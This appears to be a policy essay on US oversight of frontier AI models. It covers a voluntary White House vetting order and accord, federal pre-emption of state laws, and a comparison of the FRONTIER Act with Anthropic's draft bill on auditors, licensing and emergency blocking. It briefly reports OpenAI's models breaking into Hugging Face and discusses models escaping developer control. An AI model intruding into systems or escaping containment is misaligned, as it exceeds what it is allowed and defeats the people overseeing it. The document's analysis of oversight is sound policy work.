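The federal government has no general power to inspect frontier models. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for vetting their national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday (2026)). The government kept the details confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish them. Outsiders can't judge a review without knowing what it covers, though some secrecy is reasonable when a test involves weapons.

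Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on safety. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
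| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord is not binding, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The existing deadlines are also awkwardly ordered, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards have to be in place. An auditor could help design good controls during that month, but would then be checking its own advice.

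#### Could Congress override the states?

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The White House has proposed pre-empting state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a draft of that act, which House members circulated in June, could have overridden all three frontier laws. As of early December 2026, Congress does not seem to have enacted either proposal, so the state laws stand.

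Developers reasonably object to following three similar laws and perhaps dozens more. But if Congress overrides these state laws without passing an equivalent, Illinois's audits may never begin.

### Two proposals before Congress

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), grew out of the June draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It does not seem to have left committee. The bill would create two kinds of private check.

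A large frontier developer would hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need an "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company could not soften it first.

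Verifiers would need a licence from the Commerce Department. A verifier would lose it if the models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Verifiers would therefore risk a penalty even if nobody could sue them. The June draft would have shielded them from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The bill also tries to define adequate protection by requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, which makes it $100 billion. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities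 apart, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The two proposals differ most on who may act as an evaluator and how the government could stop a model:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence, which the government can revoke | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
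| Standards for evaluators | The department sets them and can update them | The department cannot set any |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order | The department must persuade a federal court |
| State frontier laws | Overridden | Overridden |

#### Licensing evaluators

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. An auditor that earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years would risk $50 million by writing a harsh report. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid payments that depend on the result, but it couldn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor next time.

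Licensing would set a minimum standard, but it would not remove that incentive either, because the developer would still choose its verifier. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competition between licensed verifiers would improve their methods faster than a test fixed in law would. That could happen if the government revoked licences for poor work, but the government would need enough experts to recognise it.

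#### Blocking a model

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim adds that a court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

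The argument for involving a court is that officials could misuse an emergency power to punish a company they dislike. Hashim, who criticises the draft, accepts that the executive branch has targeted Anthropic. Anthropic's concern about political misuse is therefore reasonable, even though the company would also benefit commercially from being hard to stop.

But a full hearing could take weeks, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The FRONTIER Act's orders would be faster and could reach models used only inside a company, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* on the forum LessWrong. A sensible compromise would let the department suspend a model immediately but make the order expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it. The court should consider the harm on both sides when deciding whether to extend the order.

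After the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

### Who should do the checking?

Each kind of checker has a different weakness:

| | Access | Skill | Independence |
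|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Complete | Knows its own model best | None |
| A private auditor | Whatever the law or its contract provides | Varies, and few people are qualified | Limited while the developer chooses and pays |
| A public body | Compulsory in the EU, mostly voluntary in Britain and the US | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks, but short of staff | No sales to protect, though politicians may interfere |

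Developers will always do most of the testing, because they can start before a model is finished and repeat a test overnight. Their judgement is least reliable when a bad result would delay a profitable release. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results, but outsiders learn of such decisions only when the company discloses them.

Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons that private firms rarely have. They have also found flaws that developers missed, as CAISI did in ChatGPT Agent. But a government body that depends on developers to grant access voluntarily has a reason to stay on good terms with them, which makes it less independent than it looks.

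The best arrangement would probably have developers run the routine tests, private auditors check the results and the company's procedures, and a public body handle weapons testing and decide when to stop a model. To protect the auditors' independence, the regulator should assign them and pay them from a levy on developers, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors and paid them from a central pool. The levy could extend the registration fee that the FRONTIER Act would charge large developers.

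Assigning auditors at random would be difficult at first, because few may be qualified and some of those will have worked for the developers. The regulator could instead rotate auditors who have no conflict of interest and have its own staff repeat a sample of their tests. This costs far less than repeating every audit, and auditors who don't know which tests will be repeated have a reason to do them all properly.

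This would be excessive for the CV tool. The American laws and bills on frontier models deal with catastrophes, so auditors working under them would have no reason to examine how a retailer ranks warehouse staff. The AI Act will let the tool's builder assess its own compliance, and no regulator could inspect every such product in advance. But a national authority could choose a few hiring tools at random each year, run its own name-swap tests and compare the results with what the builders reported.
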